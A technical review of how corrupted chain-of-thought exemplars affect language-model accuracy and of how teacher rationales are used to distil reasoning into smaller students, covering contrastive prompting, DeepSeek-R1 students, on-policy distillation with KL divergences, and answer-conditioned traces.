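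The two experiments damaged different things, so the drop from 91.7% to 43.8% is consistent with the nine-point loss on GSM8K. The invalid rationale for Leah's question is still about Leah, and its last step gives 39, the same as the stated answer. After shuffling, her question might come with a rationale about someone's lollipops that ends in 8, followed by the answer 39. This is much closer to the "both irrelevant" condition, which also hurt performance badly.

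Shuffling the answers did even more harm, although each rationale still fitted its question. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such exemplars teach the model to give answers without any basis. The line that states the answer may have an outsized effect in general. Garcia (2026) found in *The Last Word Often Wins* that this line explains much of the drop in performance when experimenters damage a rationale for the test question itself.

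Other shuffling results do conflict. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) ran the same test on GPT-3.5 with three exemplars of addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. Accuracy was 46.4% with intact exemplars, 45.5% with shuffled questions, 34.5% with shuffled rationales and 35.7% with shuffled answers. The task probably explains part of the difference. Every base-9 sum uses the same procedure, so a rationale for the wrong sum still shows how to do the right one, whereas a rationale for a word problem about lollipops is little help in solving one about chocolates.

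That explanation doesn't fit the results of Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*. They kept correct rationales for GSM8K but replaced the answers with random numbers, which is much like shuffling the answers. With a handful of exemplars, accuracy hardly changed. The newer models they used, such as Llama 3.1 8B, may be better at ignoring a wrong last line, but the datasets and the number of exemplars also differed.

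Yang and colleagues also tried giving models exemplars from a different task, such as questions about sports or coin flips, before GSM8K problems. Some of these prompts worked almost as well as GSM8K exemplars and clearly better than the step-by-step instruction alone. This is compatible with the collapse to 11.0% under irrelevant rationales, because a coin-flip rationale fits its own question, whereas a rationale about Patricia's hair doesn't fit a question about Leah's chocolates. Models seem to pick up how a rationale relates to its question. If the exemplars' rationales are unrelated to their questions, the model's rationale is liable to be unrelated to the new question too.

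### When the model doesn't already know the procedure

Grade-school word problems are a poor test of whether models can learn from exemplars, because models have been trained on so many of them. Base-9 addition is less familiar, and GPT-3.5 got 7.2% of Zhou and colleagues' sums right without exemplars and 46.4% with three. Here the exemplars supplied something the model couldn't readily produce itself.

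The researchers then inserted extra steps into the rationales, but kept all eight original steps and the correct answer. Irrelevant steps, such as a remark about the number of oceans on Earth, reduced accuracy to 32.1% on average. Inaccurate steps, such as "5 + 9 = 14" (true in ordinary arithmetic but not in base 9), reduced accuracy to 23.2% with two insertions, 10.1% with four, and 6.0% with six, which is below the score with no exemplars.

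These rationales still contained the entire correct method, so in one sense they were much less damaged than Leah's, yet the loss was far greater. This is hard to explain if exemplars only specify a format. The elicitation view could explain it if GPT-3.5 had learned about number bases in pretraining and the false steps interfered with recalling it. The experiment can't rule that out, but even then the model would depend on the content of the exemplars to recall the right method.

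In the same study, the effect of inaccurate steps varied by task. When translating commands such as "turn around right" into sequences of action codes, GPT-3.5 scored 8.8% without exemplars, 32.7% with clean ones and 26.0% with inaccurate steps added. On questions about family relationships, exemplars with inaccurate steps lowered its score to 32.8%, from 40.0% with no exemplars.

Models can also follow a mistake in an exemplar that closely resembles the new question. Zhang and colleagues collected 128 MultiArith problems that text-davinci-002 got wrong when given only the step-by-step instruction. They then added exemplars that the model had written itself, some of which had wrong answers. The model still failed on 46.9% of the problems when the exemplars used the most similar questions, compared with 25.8% when they used random ones.

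In one case, the model had to work out how long a chef needs to finish cooking 15 potatoes when 8 are already cooked and each takes 9 minutes. The similar exemplars were also about chefs and potatoes, and they mistakenly gave the time for all the potatoes. The model did the same and answered 135 minutes. With random exemplars, one of which was also wrong, it correctly answered 63. The model was already prone to this error, so the similar exemplars may not have caused it, but they didn't correct it as the random ones did. On two datasets with correct human rationales, similar exemplars did slightly better than random ones.

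For this reason, Auto-CoT groups the questions by similarity and takes one exemplar from each group. Accuracy on MultiArith did not fall much even when half of the exemplars chosen this way had wrong answers.

### Showing right and wrong explanations together

If models can follow bad reasoning, labelling it as bad might help. *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Chia, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 four exemplars, each with a correct explanation followed by one marked as wrong. Software produced the wrong explanations by shuffling the numbers in the correct ones. Accuracy on 500 GSM8K questions rose from 69.2% with correct explanations alone to 79.0% with both kinds.

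A preliminary experiment by Chia and colleagues casts doubt on the obvious interpretation that the model learned which mistakes to avoid. They tried five of the earlier types of damage as the wrong explanation, and all of them helped. Invalid reasoning, the most realistic kind of mistake, helped least and brought accuracy to 76.0%. Irrelevant words, as in the story about Patricia's hair, helped most and brought it to 80.2%. A model is unlikely to answer a question about chocolates with a calculation about hair, so a warning against doing so shouldn't raise accuracy by eleven points.

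The longer prompt or its clearer layout could have helped instead. A prompt with two correct explanations per question would have tested this, but the main comparisons don't include one. The starting point may also have been unusually low. In the test described above, ChatGPT scored 79.2% with only invalid exemplars, which is as high as the contrastive result, although the prompts and question samples differed.

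Zhou and colleagues have better evidence that a contrast can help a model recognise bad steps. Their method shows the model a noisy exemplar beside a single clean one and asks it to rewrite the noisy one. It discards rewrites that change the answer, then uses the rest as exemplars and answers the new question by majority voting. On base-9 sums with inaccurate steps in the exemplars, accuracy rose from 13.1% to 53.7%. Voting without rewriting reached 18.5%, and adding the clean exemplar without rewriting the others reached 33.2%, so most of the improvement came from comparing and repairing the rationales.

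### More exemplars and newer models

The experiments on invalid reasoning used only a few exemplars, and invalid rationales can lower accuracy when there are more. Yang and colleagues made GSM8K rationales false by swapping plus with minus and multiplication with division, while keeping the right answers. With four or five exemplars, accuracy was about the same as with correct rationales, consistent with the earlier studies. With 40, it was only half as high as with correct rationales. The same happened on questions about dates when they shifted the dates in the rationales by 30 days.

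Yang and colleagues also gave models coin-flip exemplars with correct reasoning and the opposite answer. The models gave the opposite answer more often as the number of exemplars grew. Pretraining would not lead a model to say that a coin showing heads is not showing heads, so the models must have learned this rule from the prompt. The researchers conclude that pretraining dominates when there are few exemplars and that the prompt gains influence as more are added.

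Exemplars can also change how long a model reasons. When the same researchers gave the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B reasoning traces as exemplars, it imitated their checking and reflection, whether or not this helped. With traces from a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, its answers to GSM8K became more than three times as long and accuracy rose from 77.0% to 82.5%. With traces from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, its answers were about six times as long and accuracy fell to 62.0%.

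The models that Yang and colleagues prompted all date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of these experiments on the leading models of 2026. Damaging a few exemplars would probably have little effect on how these newer models do on GSM8K, because they solve its problems without exemplars. A task with newly invented rules that appear only in the rationales would better test whether they can learn a method from an explanation.

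## How are a teacher's rationales used to train a student?

In rationale distillation, the developer has to choose which of the teacher's rationales to keep and what the student should learn to produce from them.

### Building the training set

Hsieh and colleagues used few-shot prompts, with about ten exemplars for each task, to get rationales from PaLM for every question in the training set.

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so a developer can ask the same question many times and get different solutions. Researchers usually keep only the solutions with correct answers, a method called *rejection sampling*. A program can check the answers when they are numbers. For some other questions, the company DeepSeek-AI had a second model compare each solution with a reference answer (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The company also removed solutions that mixed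 languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, so the filter selected for style as well as correctness.

Rejection sampling loses the hardest questions because the teacher never solves them. In *HEAL*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 solutions per problem from Qwen3-32B, and the model never reached the right answer on about 13% of hard problems from AIME 2025. The student then trains mostly on easy and medium problems. Giving the teacher the answer, as in *STaR*, recovers some of the lost questions.

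Hsieh and colleagues trained on every question instead. Where human labels existed, they paired each with PaLM's rationale, even if the rationale supported a different answer.

### Three ways to train on a rationale

At each token in the target text, the student reads the input and the target text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token. The *loss* at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token. If that token is "149" and the student gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If the student gives it 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total loss.

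Let x stand for the question, r for the teacher's rationale, a for the answer and P_S for the student's probabilities. In plain distillation, the loss for one question is:

L_label = −log P_S(a | x)

There are three main ways to add the rationale. The table shows the carpet problem as training text in each format.

| Format | What the student reads | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Jesse's room is 11 feet long and 15 feet wide. She has 16 square feet of carpet. How much more does she need? | 149 |
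| Rationale as extra input | The same question, followed by: The floor measures 11 × 15 = 165 square feet. Jesse has 16, and 165 − 16 = 149. | 149 |
| Two tasks: answer | The word "label", then the question | 149 |
| Two tasks: rationale | The word "rationale", then the question | The floor measures 11 × 15 = 165 square feet. Jesse has 16, and 165 − 16 = 149. |
| One sequence | The question | The floor measures 11 × 15 = 165 square feet. Jesse has 16, and 165 − 16 = 149. The answer is 149. |

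**The rationale as an extra input.** The student reads the question and the rationale, and learns to give the answer:

L = −log P_S(a | x, r)

With a rationale as complete as this one, the student only has to copy the last number. But a new question at test time has no rationale until the teacher writes one, so the developer must keep running the large model that distillation was supposed to replace.

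**The rationale and the answer as two tasks.** Hsieh and colleagues gave the student each question twice, with a prefix that told it which text to produce:

L = L_label + λ L_rationale, where L_rationale = −log P_S(r | x)

The developer chooses the number λ, which sets how much the rationale counts in the training loss. At test time, the student gets the "label" prefix and writes 149 immediately, using as much compute as a student trained without rationales. It can also write a rationale in a separate run if given the other prefix.

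**The rationale and then the answer as one sequence.** The student learns to write both in explain-then-predict order:

L_single = −log P_S(r, a | x) = −log P_S(r | x) − log P_S(a | x, r)

At test time, the student writes a rationale of its own and continues to the answer. With λ = 1, this formula differs from the two-task one only in its last term, where the student predicts the answer from the question and the rationale instead of from the question alone. (A developer can also put the answer first, which gives a predict-then-explain student.)

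### One answer token among forty-one

In one sequence, the loss has a separate term for every token. Suppose the rationale has 40 tokens and the answer has one:

L_single = −[log P_S(r₁ | x) + log P_S(r₂ | x, r₁) + … + log P_S(r₄₀ | x, r₁ … r₃₉)] − log P_S(a | x, r)

The answer accounts for one of the 41 terms, or 2.4%. Suppose the student gives each rationale token a probability of 0.8 and the right answer a probability of 0.01. Raising the answer's probability to 0.9 would reduce the total loss by 4.5, while raising each rationale token's probability to 0.9 would reduce it by 4.7. Imitating the teacher's wording slightly better would therefore reduce the loss more than going from an almost certainly wrong answer to a probably right one.

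The two-task format can avoid this imbalance. If λ = 1 and the program averages each task's loss over that task's own tokens, the single answer term counts as much as all 40 rationale terms together.

The count of one in 41 somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the rationale for the carpet problem already contains 149. The student has to do the subtraction when it first writes 149, and then only has to repeat the number. Even so, only a few tokens depend on correct arithmetic. Most of the others, such as "square feet", are easy to predict from the wording alone.

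### Small students that beat a large model in 2023

Hsieh and colleagues called their two-task method *Distilling step-by-step*. The teacher was PaLM, with 540 billion weights, and the students were three sizes of T5, an older Google model, with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion weights. They used four datasets: e-SNLI, ANLI (a harder collection of sentence pairs), CQA (commonsense questions) and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems). The table gives the smallest student's accuracy after training on each full dataset with human labels.

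| Training (accuracy in %) | e-SNLI | ANLI | CQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 88.4 | 43.6 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| Rationale and answer as one sequence | 88.9 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Rationale and answer as two tasks | 89.5 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |

Training the student on rationales and answers as two tasks improved accuracy on every dataset, by six points on ANLI and by one to three points on the others. Training it to produce both in one sequence made almost no difference, and on CQA the student did slightly worse than when trained on answers alone. The paper does not test why. One reason may be that the answer makes up a small share of the loss. Another may be that such a small model writes poor rationales and then bases its answers on them, much as small models did worse with chain-of-thought prompts in Wei and colleagues' experiments.

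With rationales, the student also needed fewer labelled examples. Trained on 12.5% of e-SNLI, the two-task student beat a student trained on the full dataset with answers only. It needed 25% of the examples to do this on ANLI, 75% on CQA and 80% on SVAMP.

In the best-known result, a T5 with 770 million weights, trained on 80% of ANLI, was more accurate than PaLM with a chain-of-thought prompt, although PaLM is about 700 times larger. The same T5 trained only on answers didn't match PaLM even with the whole dataset. But PaLM had seen only about ten exemplars of the task, while the student had trained on most of a dataset with human labels. The result shows that a small model can beat a large general one on the task it was trained for, which is useful to a company that needs only that task, but it doesn't show that the student reasons better than PaLM.

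Without human labels, the students learned from PaLM's answers as well as its rationales. They still beat PaLM on three of the four datasets, though on ANLI and CQA only the student with 11 billion weights did. On SVAMP, which had only 800 training questions, even that student did worse than PaLM. It caught up after Hsieh and colleagues added unlabelled questions from ASDiv to the training data.

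Most later work on reasoning has put the rationale and answer in a single sequence, the format that did worse in these experiments. The students in that work are larger than the smallest T5, and their tasks often require too many steps to solve without writing them out.

### Training on long reasoning traces

In January 2025, DeepSeek-AI used this kind of distillation at a much larger scale, with a training set of 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens. About 600,000 were reasoning problems, mostly mathematics and programming, and the rest covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. The mathematics samples averaged 6,094 tokens, so a one-token answer would account for about one in 6,000 terms of the loss.

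DeepSeek-AI trained both the students and the final version of their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, on the same reasoning traces, which came from an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1. Creating this training data took about 5,000 GPU hours, compared with 147,000 for the whole project. The teacher then went through a further round of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes its own solutions and the program rewards the good ones, such as those with correct answers.

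The students were existing models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 series. DeepSeek-AI trained each of them on the collection two or three times, treating each example as one sequence, and did no reinforcement learning on them. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded. It includes GPT-4o, which does not write a long trace, for comparison.

| Model (accuracy in %) | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
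|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama student, 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama student, 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

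MATH-500 is a sample of 500 problems from MATH, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but was far behind it on science and programming. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 79.2% on AIME. DeepSeek-AI's claim that the student was better than the best closed models therefore holds only for mathematics and only against models that don't write long traces.

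Larger students generally did better, although the gains were small above 14 billion weights. It is hard to isolate the effect of size, because the 1.5B and 7B students started from versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics, while the larger Qwen students started from general versions.

### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-R1 got much of its ability from reinforcement learning, so a small model might learn the same way without a teacher. To test this, DeepSeek-AI trained the base version of Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science, and compared it with a distilled student that also started from Qwen2.5-32B.

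| Qwen2.5-32B (accuracy in %) | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Distillation led on all four tests, by 26 points on AIME. In a similar experiment, reinforcement learning brought Qwen2-Math-7B to 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-trained version. The distilled 7B student scored 55.5%, but it started from a newer model. DeepSeek-AI chose Qwen2-Math-7B because it predates the first public reasoning models, so its training data could not have included their traces.

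One likely reason for the gap is that a small model seldom finds a good long solution, and reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model finds. A teacher's trace provides a complete solution, but someone must first have trained the teacher. DeepSeek-AI similarly concluded that distillation is economical but that further progress may need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The two methods also combine well, and DeepSeek-AI expected reinforcement learning to improve its students substantially.

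### On-policy distillation

A fixed set of correct solutions doesn't prepare a student to continue from its own mistakes. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, relate this to an older result about learning by imitation. If the learner has a small error rate ε when it follows the expert's path, its total error over T steps can grow in proportion to ε × T² in the worst case. Doubling the length of a solution could then quadruple the total error, so the problem matters more for long traces than for short rationales.

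On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text instead. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, published by an AI company, describes a simple version:

1. The student writes a solution. In the carpet problem, it might start with "11 + 15 = 26".
2. The teacher reads this text without writing anything and gives the probability that it would have assigned to each of the student's tokens.
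3. The program subtracts the logarithm of the student's probability for each token from the logarithm of the teacher's.
4. Training makes a token more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If the student gave "+" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave it 0.01, the teacher's natural log probability minus the student's is about −4.1, and training makes the student less likely to add the sides of a room. With reinforcement learning, the student would only have received a signal that its final answer was wrong. The program doesn't need an answer key and can score an unfinished solution.

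#### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when they are identical, and otherwise depends on which one comes first. Let c be the text so far, v any possible next token and P_T the teacher's probabilities:

Forward KL: KL(P_T ‖ P_S) = Σ_v P_T(v | c) × log [P_T(v | c) / P_S(v | c)]

Reverse KL: KL(P_S ‖ P_T) = Σ_v P_S(v | c) × log [P_S(v | c) / P_T(v | c)]

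Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it is large when the student gives very little probability to tokens that the teacher might produce. Reverse KL uses the student's probability as the weight instead, so it is large when the student often produces tokens that the teacher would not.

Suppose the text so far is "The floor measures". The next token could be "11" (for 11 × 15) or "15" (for 15 × 11), which are equally good. The token "16" would be a mistake, since that is the carpet Jesse already has. Here are a teacher and two invented students:

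| | "11" | "15" | "16" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | | |
| Student A | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Student B | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL favours student A, which keeps both of the teacher's options but makes the mistake 30% of the time. Reverse KL favours student B, which has nearly lost one option but rarely makes the mistake. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) calls the first tendency by its common name, *mode-covering*, and Thinking Machines call the second *mode-seeking*. The choice matters when the student is too small to copy the teacher perfectly, since a perfect copy would bring both divergences to zero.

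Ordinary training on the teacher's text minimizes a form of forward KL. The loss −log P_S, averaged over everything the teacher might write, equals the forward KL plus a constant that doesn't depend on the student. Rejection sampling changes this slightly, because the student then imitates only the teacher's solutions with correct answers.

The choice of divergence is separate from the choice of who writes the text, so a developer can also use forward KL on the student's text. Most on-policy work uses reverse KL, usually estimated from only the tokens the student wrote, as in the four steps above. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this version is the most common and needs the least computation. The average of the log differences over the student's possible next tokens is exactly the negative of the reverse KL. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence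 for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version with several teachers, in which the program sends each question to a teacher that specialises in its subject.

#### What it gains and where it fails

The Qwen team compared the methods on a small model that had already gone through ordinary distillation, in results that Thinking Machines quote.

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Added GPU hours |
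|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 55.0 | 55.6 | – |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation was more accurate than reinforcement learning and took a tenth of the GPU time. Thinking Machines obtained a similar gain with Qwen3-8B-Base. The model scored 60% on AIME 2024 after training on solutions to 400,000 prompts, and 70% after about 150 steps of on-policy distillation. The teacher in the second stage was Qwen3-8B, a fully trained model of the same size, so the teacher doesn't have to be larger. Thinking Machines calculated that on-policy distillation took 9 to 30 times less compute than ordinary distillation would have, but this relies on an estimate that ordinary distillation would need about two million prompts to reach 70%.

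The method does not check whether the answer is right. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student is asked how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan and treats the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalise the phrases that lead the student to this approach, but not the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from what the student has already written.

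Thinking Machines' description of reverse KL as "unhackable" seems too optimistic. They argue that a low value always means text to which the teacher assigns a high probability. But Song and Zheng cite an early on-policy method, MiniLLM, in which the divergence could fall while the student learned to write repetitive, very short or meaningless responses, unless the developers added safeguards. They also cite evidence that a teacher gets worse at continuing a student's solution as the student's part gets longer. The teacher is therefore least reliable late in a long trace, where the student may most need its corrections.

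Scoring only the tokens that the student wrote has another weakness. A negative score makes "+" less likely, but it doesn't identify "×" as the right replacement. The lost probability mostly goes to other tokens that were already likely. If the student almost never writes "×" here, it will learn very little from the correction. This is a good reason to start with ordinary distillation, which can teach the student tokens it would not have tried.

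### Distilled students in 2026

DeepSeek's first students are no longer strong for their size. A later student, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, scored 86% on AIME 2024, according to Thinking Machines. The original DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, had scored lower. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested an instruction-trained Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights before any further training. It scored 62.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.5% for DeepSeek's 7B student, as well as 45.8% on AIME 2025 and 55.0% on AIME 2026.

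The teachers have grown much more than the students. *DeepSeek-R1*'s traces came from a model with 671 billion weights, while *CoTranslator* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, and Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion, to teach Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion. Companies also now train their main models partly by on-policy distillation, so "distilled student" is a less distinct category than it was in 2025. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* gives Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 as examples. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, warn that open reasoning models can differ in training, style of reasoning and computing budget all at once, so it is hard to attribute a score to any one of these.

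Newer students also have less to gain, because they have already learned a lot of mathematics before distillation. *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-7B on DeepSeek-R1's rationales raised its accuracy from 64.7% to 69.4% on problems from a mathematics competition and from 70.1% to 73.1% on MATH-500. DeepSeek's own 7B student reached 92.8% on MATH-500, but it started from a mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B and trained on a much larger collection of long traces.

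Distillation can make a student worse. Kajitsuka and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights on teachers' solutions to MATH problems, then tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. In most cases, the students scored lower than they had before distillation. Earlier studies had missed this because they compared distilled students only with each other. The cause is not yet known, but the students lost less accuracy when training updated their weights fewer times, which suggests that training may have been overwriting abilities they already had.

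The same researchers then chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which the teachers beat the untrained students by more than 30 points on average. Distillation consistently helped on 10 or 11 of these, depending on the pair of teachers. They therefore advise developers to measure the student's accuracy before distillation and check that training improves it.

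## What makes a teacher's rationale a good training target?

A correct answer does not guarantee a useful rationale. In experiments by Kajitsuka and colleagues, some students lost accuracy even though they had trained only on solutions with correct answers. It also seems to matter whether the teacher already had the answer when it wrote the rationale, and whether the student can follow the rationale.

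### Letting the model see the answer

In *STaR*, a model that fails a question sees the correct answer and tries again. Zelikman and colleagues call this step *rationalisation*, and they added it because a model that trains only on its own correct solutions stops improving once it can't solve any new questions. Exemplars show the model how to justify an answer marked as correct. In one exemplar, the question is where people put their grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct. The rationale is that the answer should be the place where groceries go before checkout.

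In the earlier notation, an ordinary rationale comes from Pr(r | x) and an answer-conditioned one from Pr(r | x, a). Zelikman and colleagues thought Pr(r | x, a) might be a better source of rationales, because a model given the answer can work backwards from it.

They tested rationalisation on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. It raised accuracy on commonsense questions from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 10.1% to 10.7%, but rationalisation supplied rationales for only 0.5% of the training questions, and the model trained with it also ran for ten more rounds. On addition, rationalisation let the model learn sums of several lengths at once instead of one length after another.

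The filter on final answers also let through some very poor reasoning. One question was what a small dog is likely to bark up after a squirrel has run home. The model's rationale was that squirrels are not small dogs and the answer was therefore a tree, which is correct. With five options, a random guess is right 20% of the time, regardless of the reasoning written before it.

### A controlled test of answer-conditioned rationales

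*STaR* compared training with and without the extra rationales, so it couldn't separate the effect of seeing the answer from the effect of having more questions. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) kept the questions the same. Qwen3-8B, which was both teacher and student, wrote reasoning traces for a set of mathematics problems under two prompts, one containing only the problem and one that also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. The researchers kept only correct traces, from the 935 problems for which both prompts had produced one, and trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on each prompt's traces in the same way.

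| Test (accuracy in %) | Student of traces written without the answer | Student of traces written towards the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| Minerva (graduate-level science and mathematics) | 48.7 | 38.5 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 |

These are averages over three training runs. Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before any training, and training on the traces written without the answer barely changed that score, so nearly all of the 16.2-point gap comes from the other set making the model worse. The drop was zero on the easiest level of MATH-500, about 20 points on the two hardest levels and 27.2 points on AIME.

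Trace length doesn't explain the gap. Traces written towards the answer were about 5,800 characters shorter than the others, so Lee and colleagues cut the others to match, kept their correct answers and trained another student on them. That student scored 95.0%.

The instruction mattered much more than whether the prompt included the answer. A further comparison kept the answer in every prompt and changed only the wording around it.

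| Prompt for the teacher | Student's accuracy on MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|
| No answer | 95.1 |
| Answer, with a request to reach it | 78.9 |
| Answer, with an instruction to derive it from scratch and state it only at the end | 90.7 |
| Answer, with a neutral instruction ("final-check") | 93.7 |
| Answer, with a neutral instruction ("out-of-band") | 94.3 |

The students in the last two rows trained with a slightly different setup, in which a student trained on answer-free traces scored 96.2% in a single run. Merely showing the teacher the answer may therefore lower the student's score by about two points, rather than the one point inferred from the table.

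### Stating the answer too early

A model that knows the answer tends to announce it. For each trace c, Lee and colleagues found the first mention of the correct answer and recorded its position, pos(c), as a fraction of the trace's length. The *answer-first rate* of a collection C is the share of traces that mention the answer in the first fifth:

AFR(C) = (1 / |C|) × Σ_c 1[pos(c) < 0.2]

The term in square brackets counts 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The rate was 26.6% for traces written without the answer, 36.0% with the instruction to derive it first and 47.4% with the request to reach it. (The rate isn't zero for the first group, perhaps because short traces get to the answer quickly and a small number can turn up by chance.)

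To test whether stating the answer early causes the damage, the researchers split the 935 traces written towards the answer into 438 that stated it early and 497 that did not, and trained a student on each set. The problems in the first set might simply be worse training material, so they also trained students on the answer-free traces for the same two groups of problems.

| Problems (accuracy on MATH-500, %) | Traces written towards the answer | Traces written without it |
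|---|---|---|
| The 438 with an early answer | 64.2 | 94.0 |
| The 497 with a late answer | 86.2 | 94.8 |

In this run, late-answer traces beat early-answer ones by 22.0 points, while the choice of problems accounted for only 0.8. The difference between the two effects averaged 16.9 points over three runs. Late-answer traces still did some harm, so dropping the early ones only partly fixes the problem. Lee and colleagues also tried deleting just the line that first stated the answer from each of the 438 traces, typically 1.4% of the text, and the student's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 88.8%.

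A trace that opens with the answer is close to predict-then-explain. In the carpet problem, a teacher that has seen the answer, 149, can write it in the first line and then calculate towards it. A student that picks up this habit isn't given the answer, so it has to guess. Its behaviour on MATH-500 fits this account. The student of answer-conditioned traces stated its final answer early in 74.2% of the solutions it got wrong, compared with 44.7% of those it got right. It also wrote longer solutions than the other student, although it had trained on shorter ones, and it produced no answer within the limit on 7.4% of the problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student.

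### How far the result extends

Traces that teachers from two other families wrote to reach a known answer lowered a Qwen3-8B student's score by 14.8 and 10.2 points. On programming problems, the teacher saw a reference solution and the filter ran the code, and the loss was 9.5 points on the MBPP+ benchmark. A smaller student, Qwen3-1.7B, lost 6.9 points on average, but its three runs ranged from a loss of 16.8 to a gain of 0.2.

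Training on answer-conditioned traces had no clear penalty on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA Diamond, the student trained on these traces scored 40.2% and the other 37.6%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the two students scored 54.0% and 54.8%. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the format, in which a model selects an option and needs to derive little. That seems doubtful for GPQA, whose science questions often take several steps. The GPQA scores are also low for reasoning models of this size (DeepSeek's 7B student reached 49.1%), so perhaps the models did little reasoning there.

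The main experiment used only problems that the model could solve unaided, whereas *STaR* shows the model the answer only after it fails. So Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on its unaided solutions plus answer-conditioned ones for the problems it had failed. It scored 91.2%, compared with 95.2% when they left the failed problems out. Adding those problems lowered the score of a 7-billion-weight student of DeepSeek-R1, which had more room to improve, by only 1.5 points, and that model still ended up well above its starting point. These results can be reconciled with the gains in *STaR*, since GPT-J could hardly solve such problems and its accuracy therefore could not fall much.

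Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found a larger loss when the model was given a full solution instead of just the answer. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 on 800 of its own correct traces. The student scored 92.2% on MATH-500 before this training, 90.9% after training on traces written without help, and 65.5% after training on traces written with the solution in view. In a sample of 100 problems, the unaided traces contained about 183 words such as "wait" and "maybe", compared with about 9 in those written from a full solution. Kim and colleagues argue that the student becomes less likely to express doubt about its own steps. But the unaided traces were also six times as long, and the researchers did not control for length, so training on shorter traces may account for part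 of the loss.

Showing the teacher a solution can also fail to help in on-policy distillation. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, used a frozen copy of each student as its teacher and gave it either the problem alone or the problem with a worked solution. The teacher worked in Qwen3's thinking mode, and the student answered without it. Students did better when the teacher saw only the problem, by 15.2 points with 4 billion weights and 8.6 with 8 billion. The worked solution did help the teacher solve problems. It raised accuracy from 0% to 58.6% on problems that the 8-billion-weight model had failed twelve times. But being able to reach the answer evidently doesn't make a model good at correcting someone else's attempt. When a partial solution contained an error, teachers given the worked solution noticed it at most about a quarter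 of the time.

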